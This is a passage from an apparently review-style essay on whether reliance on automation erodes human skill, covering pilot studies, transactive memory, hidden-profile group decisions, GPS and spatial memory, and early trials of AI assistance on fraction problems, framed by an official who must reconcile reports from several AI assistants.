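Pilots are a good test of Bainbridge's argument because they start out highly trained and then spend years supervising automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, 73 per cent of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the planned route, tracks the aircraft's position and steers the aircraft along the route.

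In one part of the study, the pilots flew arrivals, approaches and aborted landings with different amounts of automated help, and the researchers counted how often they strayed from the assigned course, height or speed. The pilots mostly flew well with the autopilot off, even without the display that tells them which way to steer. They controlled their speed less well in the aborted landings, the busiest phase. Yet only 2 of the 16 said they ever practised with all this help turned off.

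The pilots had much more trouble when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, using radio beacons and paper charts. They still remembered how to work the equipment, since 15 of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Four never set the chart's final course, and seven misjudged when to abandon the landing. Three descended below the minimum permitted height, and four failed to start a descent to a height they had just read aloud from the chart. Only one pilot completed the whole sequence without such an error.

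The researchers also secretly switched off the failure warnings and then made instruments fail. In two of the three failures, only the pilot's own instrument was wrong, and others in the cockpit still gave the correct reading. In the third, every airspeed reading was false.

| Failure | Remarked that something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Strayed from assigned height or heading, or triggered the stall warning | Identified the problem |
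|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Heading indicator off | 15 of 16 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| All airspeed readings false | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but about a third did not visibly compare the suspect altimeter or heading indicator with a working one. All five who failed to check the other altimeters strayed from their assigned altitude. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling readings in their airline's training did no better than the rest. Casner and his colleagues suspect that such training covers a few familiar failures and does not prepare pilots for others.

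This is among the closest evidence on integration, because the tasks that pilots did badly have the same structure as the official's. To navigate without the computer, a pilot has to combine a chart, a beacon reading and the time into one judgment about where the aircraft is. "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it," Casner told Inside Science. To diagnose a bad altimeter, the pilot has to find a conflict between two sources and decide which one to believe. That conflict is easier to spot than the official's, because two altimeters measure the same thing and visibly disagree.

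The study also gives some evidence about which tools weaken this skill. The flight management computer combined position, route and timing for the pilots and showed the result on a map, so it resembles a general assistant more than a scoped one. The pilots struggled most with the combining that the computer had taken over. The study does not show that pilots lose this ability when they receive separate readings and combine them themselves.

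The pilots may not have lost any skill. The researchers tested only 16 volunteers, once each, at an airport most of them had never flown to. The study had no earlier measurements of the same pilots and no comparison group that had kept navigating by hand. Tracking position and diagnosing faults may always have been harder for these pilots than holding a course. Practice may also explain the difference in performance, since 11 of the 16 at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off, but none practised navigating by beacon alone.

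Casner and his colleagues describe an older experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to a set standard, kept them from flying or practicing in any other way for four months, and then compared their performance with their earlier results. The pilots' hand control held up well, but they had become clearly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of steps and recognizing abnormal situations. Together, the two studies make it likely that such thinking fades faster than hand control. But four months without flying is a much more complete break than most users of AI will ever take from combining judgments.

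What pilots do while the computer flies may matter as well. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked them whether they were thinking about the flight. Their thoughts were elsewhere 20 per cent of the time when they navigated with the flight management computer and 5 per cent without it. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of .56) and set off more stall warnings when the airspeed readings failed (.76). Pilots who follow the computer's work in their heads may be getting practice that the others miss. Attentive people may also simply do better at both, and a correlation among 16 pilots cannot show which explanation is right. If following along does preserve the skill, an official could keep hers by trying to reconcile the reports before she reads the assistant's version. However, Casner and his colleagues doubt that anyone can concentrate for long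 on a system that seldom fails.

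## What is lost when people remember who knows instead of what is known?

People relied on one another to remember things long before they relied on computers. One spouse remembers when the car needs servicing, the other remembers the children's vaccinations, and each knows to ask the other. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called this *transactive memory*, a shared memory in which each person knows who knows what. An official with five AI assistants has something similar, because she knows which one to ask about hydrology without knowing the subject herself.

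### A directory of who knows what

*Transactive Memory* (Wegner, 1987) distinguishes an item of knowledge from its label (the topic it belongs to) and its location (the person who holds it). Someone who relies on a partner remembers the label and the location but leaves the item to the partner. For the official, the item is that the barrier holds if it is 4 metres high, the label might be "flood protection", and the location might be the hydrology assistant.

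In a later paper comparing such groups with computer networks, Wegner named three processes that make the arrangement work. People have to learn who knows what (directory updating), pass new information to whoever should hold it (information allocation), and plan how to find it again through that person (retrieval coordination). If the city surveys the riverbed again, for example, someone has to realize that the new figures should go to the hydrology assistant.

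Couples develop such a system without planning it. Wegner, Erber and Raymond (1991) gave memory tasks to people who had been dating for at least three months, pairing some with their own partner and others with a stranger. The couples remembered more than the pairs of strangers, except when the researchers told each person which topics to remember. Then the couples did worse, presumably because the instructions clashed with a division of labour they already had.

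Work teams benefit too. Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) trained people to assemble a radio, either together in groups of three or individually. A week later, everyone built a radio in a group of three. Those who had trained together stayed together, and the others joined new groups. The groups that had trained together remembered more of the procedure and built better radios. The researchers concluded from videotapes that this was mainly because the members had learned who was good at what.

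Moreland and Myaskovsky (2000) trained people individually and then gave them written information about one another's skills. Their groups did about as well as groups that had trained together, so the benefit of training together doesn't seem to depend much on members getting to know and like each other. People can get much of that benefit from a written list of who is good at what, which is roughly what the official has when she opens a menu of labelled assistants.

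Lewis and Herndon (2011) report a consistently positive relationship between transactive memory and group performance in laboratory and field research, and Argote and Ren (2012) cite studies of consulting, product assembly and software development. The field studies are weaker evidence that transactive memory improves performance, because a team's success may lead its members to credit each other with expertise.

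People who rely on transactive memory also give up some double-checking. On the usual questionnaire for measuring it, which Kyle Lewis published in 2003, a team scores lower if its members say they wanted to double-check information from the others. That makes sense for a team building radios, where checking a competent colleague wastes time. But the official would have found the two barrier heights only by looking into answers she had good reason to trust.

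### The internet as a memory partner

Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011) proposed that people now treat the internet as they treat a knowledgeable partner. In one experiment, students typed 40 trivia statements into a computer, such as that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain. Half believed the computer would save the statements, and half believed it would erase them. The students who thought it would erase the statements remembered more. Asking students to remember the statements made no clear difference, whereas students who copied patterns in a study by Grinschgl and her colleagues learned much more when they expected a test.

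In another experiment, the computer told students which of six folders it had saved each statement in. They later recalled about a quarter of the statements and about half of the folders. This finding is the closest to Wegner's idea, since the students seemed to remember where a statement was saved but forget the statement itself. However, the folder test was easier, because students were reminded of the statement and had a one in six chance of guessing the right folder, while they had to produce the statements from memory.

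The best-known experiment tested whether hard questions make people think of the internet. Students answered easy or hard trivia questions and then named the colour of words on a screen. People name the colour more slowly when the word is already on their mind. After hard questions, the students were especially slow to name the colour of words such as "Google".

Camerer, Dreber and colleagues repeated that experiment with 234 participants and found no significant effect. It was one of 21 published experiments they repeated for *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (2018). Betsy Sparrow objected that they had shown each word more than once, asked people to hold a number in memory for a whole block of words instead of one word at a time, and used computer terms dating from 2006.

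In *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"*, Hesselmann (2020) corrected all three points and tested 117 people in Germany. After hard questions, the 89 people in his main analysis took an average of 821 milliseconds to name the colour of internet words and 825 milliseconds for other words. The data were about five times more likely if the effect did not exist than if it did. He also noticed that the original paper reported its main result for only four of the words, so each average came from very few responses per person.

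Most of Hesselmann's participants still said they would look up a hard question online. The failed replications therefore cast doubt on an automatic mental link between hard questions and the internet, but they don't show that people remember saved facts as well as unsaved ones. Schooler and Storm (2021) found that people remembered saved information less well than deleted information when they thought the saving was reliable. This fits Stone and Storm's finding that saving a file freed memory for new words only when people could count on getting the file back.

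*Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024), a meta-analysis, does not provide a usable estimate of how large such effects are. Gong and Yang pooled 35 comparisons from 22 articles and report a moderate average effect, but the individual effects ranged from −0.85 to 4.38 standard deviations, and the studies measured very different things. One category combines the paper by Sparrow and her colleagues with a study of smartphone-based memory training for older adults. For measures of cognition, the average effect was 0.56, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 1.28, so the true effect could be zero. Gong and Yang also left out unpublished studies, which are more likely to have found no effect.

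This research moderately supports the claim that people memorize less when they trust an outside source to store the information. It does not support the claim that their ability to remember gets worse, because every experiment by Sparrow and her colleagues tested people on material from the same session.

### Mistaking access for knowledge

Someone who knows that she doesn't understand hydrology can allow for her ignorance, but she may fail to do so if using a hydrology assistant makes her feel that she understands the subject. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) found signs of such an illusion in nine experiments. In the basic design, some participants searched online for explanations of everyday things, such as how a zip works, and others answered without the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could explain, without outside help, unrelated matters such as why cloudy nights are warmer.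 Those who had searched gave themselves higher ratings.

*Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (Eliseev and Marsh, 2023) reports a similar effect in four experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching. In the last experiment, people who only saw a list of search results before reading were as confident as those who had searched. Seeing the results first may have made the explanations feel familiar.

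These experiments measured people's confidence but not whether it was justified. In *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks* (Mattes and Pieschl, 2022), 166 people wrote explanations with and without the internet. Raters who didn't know which explanations were written with the internet scored them out of 7. Before writing, people overestimated the score they would get by 0.60 points with the internet and 0.25 without it. The difference is small and statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which the researchers used because they had predicted its direction. An earlier experiment by Pieschl found a larger difference.

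Mattes and Pieschl then showed people the scoring guide, which gave full marks only for an explanation that covered the important elements and how they depend on one another. People judged their answers more accurately with the guide, especially after using the internet. Part of the overconfidence may therefore come from a low standard for a good explanation. An official who asks herself whether she understands the five reports will probably say yes, but she might be less sure if she had to write down how each report depends on the others.

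The illusion also occurs without computers. According to *Too humble for words*, people rate their own ability to explain a natural phenomenon higher when they hear that experts understand it. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* (2023) lists six papers that found the illusion and one that did not, and adds that it may do little harm to doctors who will have the same reference works at hand when they treat patients.

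That defence works for facts a doctor can look up. It works less well for combining judgments, because the official still has to compare her assistants' answers herself, even though the assistants stay available. If she feels she understands the barrier, she is less likely to ask what height each answer was based on.

AI users also overestimate their results. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study in which Fernandes and colleagues gave people 20 logical reasoning problems from a law-school admission test. People using a language model did better but still overestimated their scores by about 4 points. In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, researcher Robin Welsch explains that most of them asked the AI about each problem only once and accepted the result. But they were estimating the score they got with the AI's help, so the study doesn't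 show that they mistook the AI's knowledge for their own.

### When each person holds part of the answer

Psychologists have a standard experiment for situations in which the pieces of an answer lie with different people. They call it a *hidden profile*, because the facts that make one option the best are spread out so that nobody can see its full strength alone. Suppose three specialists advise a city on where to build a flood barrier, and that every advantage counts equally:

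| Adviser | Advantages of site A she knows | Advantages of site B she knows | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Cheaper, quicker to build | Firmer ground | A |
| Lawyer | Cheaper, quicker to build | No land to buy | A |
| Ecologist | Cheaper, quicker to build | Spares the salt marsh | A |
| All three together | 2 advantages | 3 advantages | B |

Each adviser knows two advantages of A and one of B, so she sensibly prefers A. Together they know three advantages of B and only two of A. If they vote, A wins three to nothing, and the vote looks like strong evidence because three different specialists agree. But the vote counts A's two advantages, price and building time, three times each, and it counts each advantage of B only once. No rule for combining the three verdicts can fix this, because the verdicts don't contain the facts that favour B. Mechanical combination gives the right answer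 here only if someone collects those facts first.

The advisers may not find B even if they talk. Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. In some groups, every member read everything about all three candidates, and more than four fifths of those groups chose the strongest one. In other groups, each member saw only some of the strongest candidate's good points. The members of each group together still had all the information, but fewer than a quarter of these groups chose the strongest candidate.

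Part of the reason is arithmetic, as Stasser and Titus later showed. If each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability *p*, and *n* people know it, the chance that it comes up is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 0.3, a fact that all three advisers know comes up 66 per cent of the time, and one that only a single adviser knows comes up 30 per cent of the time. All three advantages of site B come up in about 3 per cent of discussions (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). The advisers would spend most of the meeting on facts they all already knew.

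Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) pooled 65 studies of hidden profiles with more than 3,000 groups. Groups with divided information were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. They also talked far more about facts everyone knew than about facts only one member knew. Groups that brought out more of these unshared facts made better decisions. It made no difference whether groups met in person or communicated by computer.

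Unlike these groups, the official reads all five reports herself, so she doesn't depend on anyone to speak up. However, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) found that pooling the facts is often not enough. They let people form a preference from partial information and then showed them everything. Many stayed with their first choice because they gave more weight to facts that supported it. If the official reads the favourable hydrology report first, she could likewise give more weight to facts in the other four that support it.

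She also loses her advantage if her assistants send her verdicts instead of facts. Five messages of "no objection" would leave her no better off than someone counting the advisers' votes. Short answers save her time, but they can leave out the facts she needs to compare.

### Knowing whom to ask and noticing a conflict

Knowing who knows what can help a group with hidden profiles, problems whose best answer emerges only when members pool information they hold separately. Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995) had groups of three solve a murder mystery in which each member had extra clues about one suspect. When the researchers told the whole group who had extra clues about which suspect, members brought up more of those clues and solved the case more often. Telling each member only about her own expertise did not help. People are more likely to ask for information when they know who has it.

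But everyone in that experiment could see the labels the clues came under. Once the group knew who had studied which suspect, it knew what to ask each person. The city official's directory is just as good, and she used it to get correct answers about floods and money. In Wegner's terms, the conflict is between the items, which she has left to the assistants. The labels "flood protection" and "cost" don't conflict, and neither do the locations. She could ask either assistant about the mismatch, but first she would have to suspect that there was one.

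The barrier decision is harder than a hidden profile in this respect. The three advisers only have to pool their facts and count them to find that site B has more in its favor, but the official has to compare what the reports assume, and counting doesn't help with that.

Human colleagues sometimes make that comparison for her without being asked. An engineer and an accountant who work on the same project meet, copy each other into messages and complain about each other's figures. Eventually the accountant mentions 3.5 metres and the engineer objects. Each also has a directory of who knows what, and can work out who should hear about a change. An assistant that has received only the request about cost has no information about the height the hydrology assistant used. *Transactive Memory Reconstructed* makes a similar distinction in philosophical terms, arguing that some groups of people work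 as shared memory systems but that there is little reason to think a person and the internet do.

AI tools have advantages that colleagues lack. The official can put the same question to an assistant ten times, at any hour, and ask for every assumption behind a figure. Much of what goes wrong in hidden-profile groups happens because people don't mention what they know, and she can largely avoid that by asking each assistant for a full list. She can also give all five reports to each assistant and ask what in the other four contradicts its own. Five human specialists would need days to do that and might refuse. Developers can also build in this exchange by letting assistants share files or setting up teams of AI agents that pass results to one another.

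An official's knowledge of what each AI tool is good at can also go out of date without the official noticing. People learn over years that a certain engineer is careful with river work but unreliable on deadlines, and this usually stays true. But a developer can replace the model behind an assistant overnight and keep the assistant's name, so what the official learned about it may no longer be true.

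Over a longer period, it matters how much someone learns from the people or tools they consult. An official who has spent years arguing with engineers and accountants picks up some of what they know. Tools may teach less. *Information without knowledge* (Fisher, Smiley and Grillo, 2021) reports five experiments in which people who searched for information online learned less of it than people who were given the same information. The experiments concern facts, and nobody has followed officials through years of consulting either people or machines. If the result does extend to them, an official who relies on tools will know where to ask about hydrology or cost but have little idea which answers to compare, and she can't look that up under either subject.

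## Does GPS weaken the mental map or only memory for the route?

A driver who follows satellite navigation (GPS) can reach any address in a city without learning how the city is laid out. Every instruction is correct, but she learns little from "turn left in 200 metres" about where the hospital is relative to the station. Navigation is the closest well-studied parallel to the official's problem, because both women receive correct partial answers and have to combine them themselves if they want to understand the whole.

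GPS could weaken a driver's memory of the route just driven, her mental map of the city, or her ability to form such a map anywhere. Only the last of these would count as deskilling. There is some evidence that people learn less about a place when they follow GPS through it, and much weaker evidence that they lose the ability to learn places.

### Joining two routes into one map

*Using a picture (or a thousand words) for supporting spatial knowledge* (Jaeger, Weisberg and colleagues, 2023) describes route knowledge as the sequence of actions that leads from one point to another. Survey knowledge is a map-like knowledge of where places are relative to one another. Someone who has it can point to a landmark that is out of sight or take a new shortcut.

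A test called Virtual Silcton measures both. Participants walk through a virtual college campus along two separate routes, each with four buildings whose names and positions they have to learn. They then walk two paths that connect the routes. Afterwards, they stand at each virtual building in turn and point to the other seven. The two buildings are on the same route in 24 of the 56 trials and on different routes in the other 32, where participants have to combine what they learned on separate walks. The score is the angle between the direction they point in and the true one, and guessing gives an average error of 90 degrees.

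A within-route question for the official would be what barrier height the hydrology report assumes, and a between-route question would be whether the hydrology and cost reports describe the same barrier.

People fall into three groups on this test. Integrators point accurately both within and between routes, non-integrators point accurately only within a route, and imprecise navigators do badly at both. In earlier studies, where participants had no GPS, the ratio was roughly 1:2:1, so about half had learned each route but could not relate the two.

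*Beyond small-scale spatial skills* (Nazareth, Newcombe and colleagues, 2019) compared geologists, who constantly have to relate distant places in their fieldwork, with psychologists of similar experience and with undergraduates.

| Group | Average error within a route | Average error between routes | Integrators | Non-integrators | Imprecise navigators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geologists | 17° | 36° | 16 | 10 | 2 |
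| Psychologists | 23° | 47° | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Undergraduates | 24° | 46° | 84 | 131 | 79 |

More than half of the geologists were integrators, compared with 29 per cent of the undergraduates. The psychologists did no better than the undergraduates, so a long education alone doesn't seem to help. But the comparison can't show whether geology makes people good navigators or attracts people who already navigate well.

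### What people learn while following GPS

*GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 23 studies and pooled results from 18. People who used GPS more tended to know an environment less well (a correlation of −.18, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −.28 to −.08) and to rate their own sense of direction lower (−.25, from −.39 to −.12). GPS use had no statistically significant correlation with how well people found their way to a destination (.07, from −.28 to .41). That interval is wide enough that GPS could be moderately harmful or moderately helpful.

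A correlation of −.18 is small. If both measures follow a bell curve, someone who uses GPS more than average has about a 56 per cent chance of knowing the environment less well than average, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated.

That figure also combines two kinds of study with different results. Six were experiments in which some participants learned a place with GPS and others learned it with a map, a compass, directions from other people or no help. GPS users did worse in two experiments, better in two and about equally well in two. The other five studies were correlational. In four, people reported their GPS habits, and in one, researchers tracked how long participants looked at a GPS-like map. In all five, heavier use went with poorer knowledge.

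Experiments are usually better evidence about causes, so their mixed results are a reason for doubt. But the two that favoured GPS are not very convincing. One let participants keep the device during the test. In the other, GPS users drew more of the paths than people who had asked for directions, but remembered no more landmarks.

The unfavourable experiments vary in quality too. Ishikawa and colleagues (2008) found that people who walked with GPS drew their routes and judged directions less accurately than people who walked without an aid, but an experimenter had already led the unaided group along each route once. In a fairer comparison by Münzer and colleagues (2012), participants made fewer wrong turns with turn-by-turn guidance than with a map or compass, but learned the layout less well. These results are consistent with GPS helping people to follow a route but leaving them with a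 poorer mental map.

Even a perfect experiment of this kind shows only what people learned about one place in one session. There is little evidence on how people find their way after using GPS, because eight of the nine wayfinding experiments in the review measured performance while participants were still using it. In the ninth, by Fajnerová and colleagues (2018), participants wore augmented-reality glasses with GPS for about three hours a week. After three months, they found their way without a marked path about as well as people who had not worn the glasses.

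That design is close to what is needed to test deskilling, but three hours a week for three months is a small amount. Miola and colleagues also rated the study's risk of bias as high. They rated the risk as moderate or high in 69 per cent of all the studies, partly because most of the experiments did not report how reliable their tests were.

### A three-year study of drivers in Montreal

The best-known evidence for a lasting loss comes from Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*. They studied 50 drivers aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week. They estimated each driver's lifetime hours of GPS use from detailed interviews, then tested the drivers in two virtual mazes without a navigation aid.

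One maze had twelve paths leading out from a centre, surrounded by landmarks such as pyramids and mountains. Participants saw the paths in six neighbouring pairs and learned which path in each pair led to an object. The researchers then paired the paths differently, so a path that had been on the left of its pair could now be on the right. After such a switch, someone who had learned "go left when I see the pyramids" would choose the wrong path, but someone who had learned where the path lay relative to the pyramids would still find the object.

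The other maze had eight paths. Participants collected objects from four of them while barriers blocked the rest, then had to find the remaining objects with all eight open. They could do this by remembering where the paths were relative to several landmarks, or by counting paths from the starting position. Afterwards they drew a map of the maze and explained how they had solved it.

About three years later, 13 of the 50 drivers retook the tests. The table shows how performance correlated with hours of GPS use. A negative correlation means that heavier users scored lower or, in the second column, that their scores fell more. An asterisk means that the 95 per cent interval excludes zero.

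| Measure | Lifetime GPS hours (50 drivers) | GPS hours between tests (13 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve-path maze, first trial with new pairs | −.22* | .05 |
| Twelve-path maze, second trial with new pairs | −.08 | −.68* |
| Map drawing | −.22* | −.52* |
| Use of a landmark-based strategy | −.20* | −.27 |
| Number of landmarks used | −.21* | −.32* |
| Number of landmarks noticed | −.26* | −.57 |

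Dahmani and Bohbot infer that GPS use probably caused the decline, rather than poor navigators using GPS more. They argue that if poor navigators did use GPS more, heavy users would rate their own sense of direction as poor, but lifetime GPS hours were almost unrelated to those ratings (r = .07). Drivers who used GPS more during the three years also did not report a clear decline in their sense of direction, although their test scores fell more.

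This argument relies on self-ratings to identify poor navigators, but the ratings were a poor measure of navigation ability. They were unrelated to every measure in the eight-path maze. In the other maze, people who rated their sense of direction highly did worse on the second trial with new pairs. Drivers could therefore have used GPS because they were poor navigators, even if their ratings didn't show it.

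The follow-up was also too small to test the alternative. The correlation between GPS hours and changes in self-rated sense of direction was .29, with an interval from −.92 to .98, so the true correlation could be strongly negative or strongly positive. Something else could also explain both changes. For example, a driver who lost interest in finding her own way might use GPS more and pay less attention to landmarks in a maze.

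The results also differ between the two columns. Among the 50 drivers, GPS hours were related to the first trial with new pairs but hardly to the second, while among the 13 they were related to the second but hardly to the first. Only map drawing and the number of landmarks used gave clear results both times. The researchers calculated 55 correlations between their measures of GPS use and maze performance. The intervals for 16 of them excluded zero, all in the predicted direction, whereas chance alone would produce about three. Many of the measures overlap, though, so these aren't 16 separate confirmations.

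Heavy users may have preferred another method without losing the ability to use landmarks. Lifetime GPS hours did not predict how quickly people learned either maze. Among the 17 people who had used the landmark-based strategy, heavier GPS users noticed fewer landmarks, but they were not clearly slower or less accurate, and their maps were not clearly worse. With so few people, the analysis could easily have missed a real difference. Dahmani and Bohbot caution against strong conclusions because the correlations in the small follow-up could be spurious.

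### Do heavy users navigate worse in other studies?

If GPS damages the general ability to form mental maps, heavy users should do worse on a test like Virtual Silcton. Ruginski and colleagues (2019) found that they did. Differences in two basic spatial abilities, rotating objects in the mind and imagining a scene from another viewpoint, seemed to explain the link. But the researchers measured GPS use with a single question.

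In *How is GPS used?*, Topete, He and colleagues (2024) measured GPS use in more detail. Among 61 students who took the Silcton test, those who felt more dependent on GPS scored lower (r = −.34), which supports the earlier finding. However, scores were not clearly related to how often students used turn-by-turn directions (r = −.23), and were unrelated to how often they used GPS to plan routes or check traffic. The researchers also failed to confirm the link between dependence and the two basic abilities.

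Feeling dependent on GPS is a poor measure of exposure to it, because people who get lost easily need GPS more, whatever the cause. If lack of practice caused the poor scores, use of turn-by-turn directions should predict them at least as well as dependence does. It predicted them less well, but 61 students are too few to show that the two predictors really differ.

The students may also have practiced finding their own way more than their GPS use suggests. They reported using GPS less in places they knew, and they used it most to check travel times and traffic, which they couldn't have learned from a mental map.

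*Development of a self-report measure of GPS uses* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) points the opposite way. Its 200 participants watched a video of a virtual city and then drew a map of it. Those who used GPS more for orientation felt more dependent on it but scored higher on the map. Perhaps some people look at the map on the screen to understand where they are, while others just wait for the next instruction.

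The largest of these studies found no sign of a general loss. Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues (2025), in *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, surveyed and tested 895 drivers aged 65 or over, 82 per cent of whom used GPS. More frequent users rated their own orientation as worse, but they did no worse on tests of orientation or memory. When the researchers grouped people by the situations in which they used GPS, they found only that those who kept it as a backup in case they forgot a route were worse than non-users at remembering where they had come across information. Their poorer memory may well be why they wanted a backup.

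Most of these drivers had learned to find their way decades before GPS became common, and Morrissey and colleagues suggest that the drivers' abilities may have formed by then. The results count against deskilling among people who learned first and used the tool later, but provide little evidence about never-skilling. Topete and colleagues think GPS may do more harm to people who start using it before they learn to drive, but their study did not test this.

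GPS may also give some people more experience of getting around. Among the older drivers with poor measured orientation, GPS users drove about 6,400 miles a year and non-users about 5,000. GPS may not have caused the extra driving, since people who drive a lot have more reason to buy a navigation system.

### Practice and the design of the aid

The evidence that practice builds this ability is stronger than the evidence that GPS weakens it. London taxi drivers have to memorize the layout of thousands of streets to get a licence. Woollett and Maguire (2011) tested and scanned 79 trainees at the start of their training and tested them again three to four years later, when 39 had qualified. The successful trainees had become better at judging how London landmarks lie relative to one another. They had also gained grey matter in the back of the hippocampus, a brain region important for spatial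 memory. Trainees who failed and people who had never trained showed no such growth.

The groups had been similar at the start, so it is less likely that the successful trainees already had unusual brains. But the researchers could not decide at random who would qualify. The gain was also narrow. The new taxi drivers did worse than the comparison group at remembering a complex drawing, so learning London had not improved their spatial memory in general and may even have weakened some of it.

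A single university course may help too. Nazareth and colleagues tested 90 students at the start of a semester, 47 of them on an introductory course in geographic information systems (software for mapping and analysing spatial data) and the rest on a communications course. By the end, the mapping students' average error between routes fell from 44 to 35 degrees, while the communications students' error fell only from 48 to 46. Both groups improved within routes, and the researchers could not show that either improved faster.

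This suggests that practice at relating places to each other helps people combine routes they learned separately, even when they practice at a desk. However, the students chose their own courses, and the mapping students began with better spatial working memory, so they might have improved faster on any course.

If practice matters, designers might be able to preserve some of it by changing what the device shows. For example, instead of giving turn-by-turn instructions, it could give a route preview, which shows the whole route on a map and leaves the user to follow it. Savino, de Bellis and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating route preview as an alternative to turn-by-turn navigation in pedestrian mobility*, randomly assigned 195 students to use either a route preview or turn-by-turn instructions as they walked routes of about 1.5 kilometres near their campus in Melbourne. Afterwards, the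 students drew the route from memory.

Students with the preview drew 87 per cent of the turns correctly, and those with turn-by-turn instructions drew 86 per cent. The two groups also made similar numbers of navigation errors and looked at their phones about equally often. The preview therefore seems to be a workable alternative, but the study gives no evidence that it helps people learn. The study had too few participants to detect anything but a large difference, and it tested memory for only a single route, so a student could have drawn every turn correctly without knowing which direction the campus was in.

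Adding landmarks to navigation instructions looks more promising. Morrissey and colleagues cite an experiment by Wunderlich and Gramann (2021) in which people learned more about an unfamiliar environment when the instructions included landmarks. Travellers can recognize a landmark later, whereas a distance and a turn apply only at that moment.

In *This is not the way* (Yüksel, Boogaart and Weisberg, 2025), a compass did not seem to help people combine routes, even though north is the same on all of them. In the first experiment, 56 people explored the virtual campus Silcton in a virtual-reality headset while walking on a treadmill, and about half of them had a compass. The average error between routes was 52 degrees with the compass and 49 without it, and the data were about three times more likely if the compass had no effect than if it had one. In a second experiment, a mountain range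 visible from most of the campus did not clearly work better than the compass.

People who could later recall the direction of the compass or the mountains did know the campus better. Either good navigators used the cue, or they remembered its direction along with everything else. Either way, giving people a common reference was not enough to make them relate the two routes to it. The same could happen if someone gave the official a table of the assumptions behind all five reports, because she would still have to compare the entries.

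Having people draw a map themselves did not reliably help either. Jaeger and colleagues had 172 students explore Silcton, then draw a map of it, write directions or do an unrelated word puzzle, and then explore it again. They found little evidence that drawing the map or writing the directions improved what students knew at the end. In a second study, students given a finished map or written directions showed similarly limited gains.

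### What carries over to judgment

The GPS studies apply best to people who let a tool do the combining for them. Turn-by-turn guidance joins the streets into a complete route, so the driver can reach her destination without relating any two places, much as the flight computer spared airline pilots from working out their position. A general assistant likewise combines the judgments for the official. With five scoped assistants, she has to combine them herself, more like someone who has walked both routes in Silcton and has to point from one to the other. None of the GPS studies shows how years of doing that would affect her ability.

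A city also has only one layout. Two correct sets of directions through it always fit on the same map, so a driver who can't make them fit knows that she has misunderstood something. But two correct reports can describe barriers of different heights, and the official has to find out whether they fit together. She also has to weigh the cost of the barrier against the harm to a salt marsh, and pointing to a building involves no comparable judgment. Navigation research therefore provides some evidence about how people relate the parts of a problem to one another, but very little about how they choose what to ask, weigh the answers or commit to a decision.

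Navigation and judgment also differ in how soon people discover a mistake. A driver whose phone dies somewhere unfamiliar knows within minutes that she is lost, and she can ask for directions and pay more attention next time. The official may wait decades for a flood to expose her mistake, so nothing would push her to recover an ability she was losing. So although the evidence that GPS does lasting harm is weak, this is only limited reassurance about judgment.

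## What have studies of AI use found about people's thinking afterwards?

Studies of AI users test the worry more directly than studies of drivers and pilots do. In several randomized trials, people who had let an AI system answer for them did worse than others once they could no longer use it. In other trials, people who had used AI learned more than those who had not, and still seemed to know slightly more a week later. The effect seems to depend largely on whether the AI replaced people's own practice. But most of the trials lasted no more than a few hours, which is too short for anyone to lose an established skill.

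### Fractions and reading after the AI is gone

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3, and some had the language model GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model had already been given each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three additional problems.

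The AI group solved 57 per cent of those last problems, compared with 73 per cent for a control group that had worked alone throughout. The AI group also skipped more of them, 20 per cent against 11 per cent. Nobody lost money for a wrong answer, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that people had given up.

Part of the gap may come from how the researchers decided whom to include. They left out people who had solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, because such people presumably couldn't do fractions at all. But anyone in the AI group could reach 3 by copying the AI's answers. Together with a check for inattention, the rule removed 41 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The AI group therefore probably kept some weak solvers like those removed from the control group.

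The researchers corrected this in the second experiment, with 667 people. Everyone first tried three easy problems without help, and the researchers excluded people who solved none of them, which removed about the same share of each group. The AI group solved 71 per cent of the last three problems and the control group 77 per cent. The difference was still statistically significant but smaller, at 0.19 standard deviations compared with 0.42 in the first experiment. The AI group skipped 10 per cent of the problems and the control group 7 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

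The researchers also asked people in the AI group how they had used it:

| Use of the AI | People | Share of the last problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% |
| Control group, which had no AI | 277 | 77% |

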